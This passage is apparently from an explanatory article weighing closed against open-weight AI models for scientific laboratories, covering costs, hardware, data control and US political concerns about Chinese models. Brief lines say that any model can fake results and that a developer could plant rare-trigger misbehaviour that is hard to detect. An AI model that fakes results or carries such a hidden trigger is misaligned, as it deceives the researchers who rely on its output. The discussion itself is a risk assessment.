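which means F has to be less than 4.5c. If a task costs $10 with Opus 5.5, Ergo saves money as long as a failure costs under $45, or about two hours of a postdoc on $40,000 a year. That is plausible for a program that crashes, but not for a wrong number that nobody notices until after publication.

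Where a test can catch every failure automatically, a laboratory can use both, giving each task to Ergo first and passing only the failures to Opus 5.5. This would cost 45% as much as using Opus 5.5 for everything and would solve at least as many tasks. Most of the work would also continue if Opus 5.5 were unavailable for three weeks.

Coding is only part of research, and a coding test score is weak evidence of how well a model interprets an experiment. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two other coding tests. The French company Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in October. To find out which of these models suits its field, a laboratory will probably have to test them on problems it has already solved.

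Open weights can be run in two ways, with different consequences:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model rented from a host | Open-weight model on the laboratory's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the version lasts | Until the provider changes or retires it | As long as some host offers it | As long as the laboratory keeps it |
| Who can cut off access | The provider or a government | Any one host, but others may take over | Nobody from a distance |
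| Who can see the data | The provider, within its terms | The host, within its terms | The laboratory |
| Hardware to buy | None | None | A great deal for the largest models |
| Can it fake a result? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Owning a model's weights makes it easier to study, because researchers can look inside it and run the same test on the same version many times. But as the last row shows, owning the weights doesn't make the model honest or predictable. A rerun may still produce different text, because models choose words partly at random and small differences between machines can change the result. Laboratories should therefore keep the outputs as well as the weights.

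Hardware is the main obstacle to keeping a large model in-house. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100, a common research chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights of a model like Large 4 would take 13 chips, and processing text would require additional memory. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the number of chips needed for the weights to seven, usually with some loss of quality.

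If a machine that can run a suitable open model costs $400,000, lasts four years and needs another $50,000 a year for power and staff, the total is $150,000 a year. A laboratory that would otherwise spend $20,000 a year on a closed model would spend far more by buying one. Eight such laboratories sharing a machine would together save $10,000 a year, provided that the open model is good enough for their work. Independence therefore makes more sense for a university or a country to pursue than for a single professor.

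### Chinese models and public computing

Chinese developers' lead in open-weight models also creates a political risk. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report objecting to American companies' use of these models. The Record reported that the chairs consider the models a security risk that would take years to remove later. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

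A model on a disconnected computer can't send data anywhere, which removes part of the concern. But its developer could have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances, and users would struggle to detect this by inspecting its billions of parameters. An agent that writes code for a hospital or a telescope could do damage without contacting China, while the risk is much smaller for a laboratory that analyses old temperature records. The proposal covers contracts and infrastructure, not ordinary research grants, though universities often apply the strictest rule to everyone for simplicity.

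An American scientist could therefore switch to an open-weight model to escape one government restriction and then run into another. Her university could forbid her to use the model, even though Congress couldn't delete her copy. Ergo is meant for such users, since Amazon presents it as an American alternative. But they would still depend on companies, because Ergo will look weak in a year or two and Amazon will decide whether to publish its successor's weights.

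Publicly funded models would reduce dependence on private providers. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, in September 2025, along with documentation of its training data. It was always well behind the best closed models of its day. But open training data would let outsiders check what a model was trained on, which nobody could do in the ART dispute.

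Governments are spending more on computers than on models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more. Public centres could run open-weight models for laboratories that can't afford 13 H100 GPUs, if scientists get a fair share of the machines. These laboratories would still depend on someone else's hardware, but its owner would not be competing with them to publish.

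### What private providers offer

Most scientists use closed models because they work better, and the advantage can be large. One example is the design of binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, which is how many medicines work. Designing one used to take protein engineers months per target, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that in later trials, Claude models designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35% of the designs bound, compared with a typical 10 to 15% in the field. Two outside laboratories tested the designs. For a group that can afford to test 20 proteins, that means four to seven successes instead of two or three. Waiting for open-weight models to catch up could therefore delay new medicines.

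Providers also do maintenance that universities are bad at paying for. Claude Science connects more than 60 scientific databases and tools (Poltorak, 2026, *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help*), and someone has to repair those connections whenever a database changes its format. A laboratory with its own model would have to find a student to do this routine work, which would do little to train them as a scientist.

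Some of the benefits don't depend on continued access to a provider's model. Mythos 5.1 rewrote parts of seven open-source biology models so that they ran up to 2.5 times as fast with identical outputs, and Anthropic plans to publish the code. Fable 5.1 used old radar images to make a sharper elevation map of a third of Venus, which Anthropic has released under a licence that allows reuse. Laboratories can keep such code and data whatever happens to the provider, as they can the exact programs that Schwartz built with an agent. This suggests that laboratories could sensibly use closed models to make tools and data that will work without them.

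When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on the design of virus shells for gene therapy, it found an ability that could help patients and that, "in the wrong hands, could enable the design of dangerous viruses". If somebody finds a way round a filter, the provider of a closed model can tighten it the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies. This is a good reason to keep the most capable models closed for a while, particularly in biology. Keeping them closed also makes the vetting schemes more important, because a cancer researcher outside the United States has as good a claim to the full model as one inside it.
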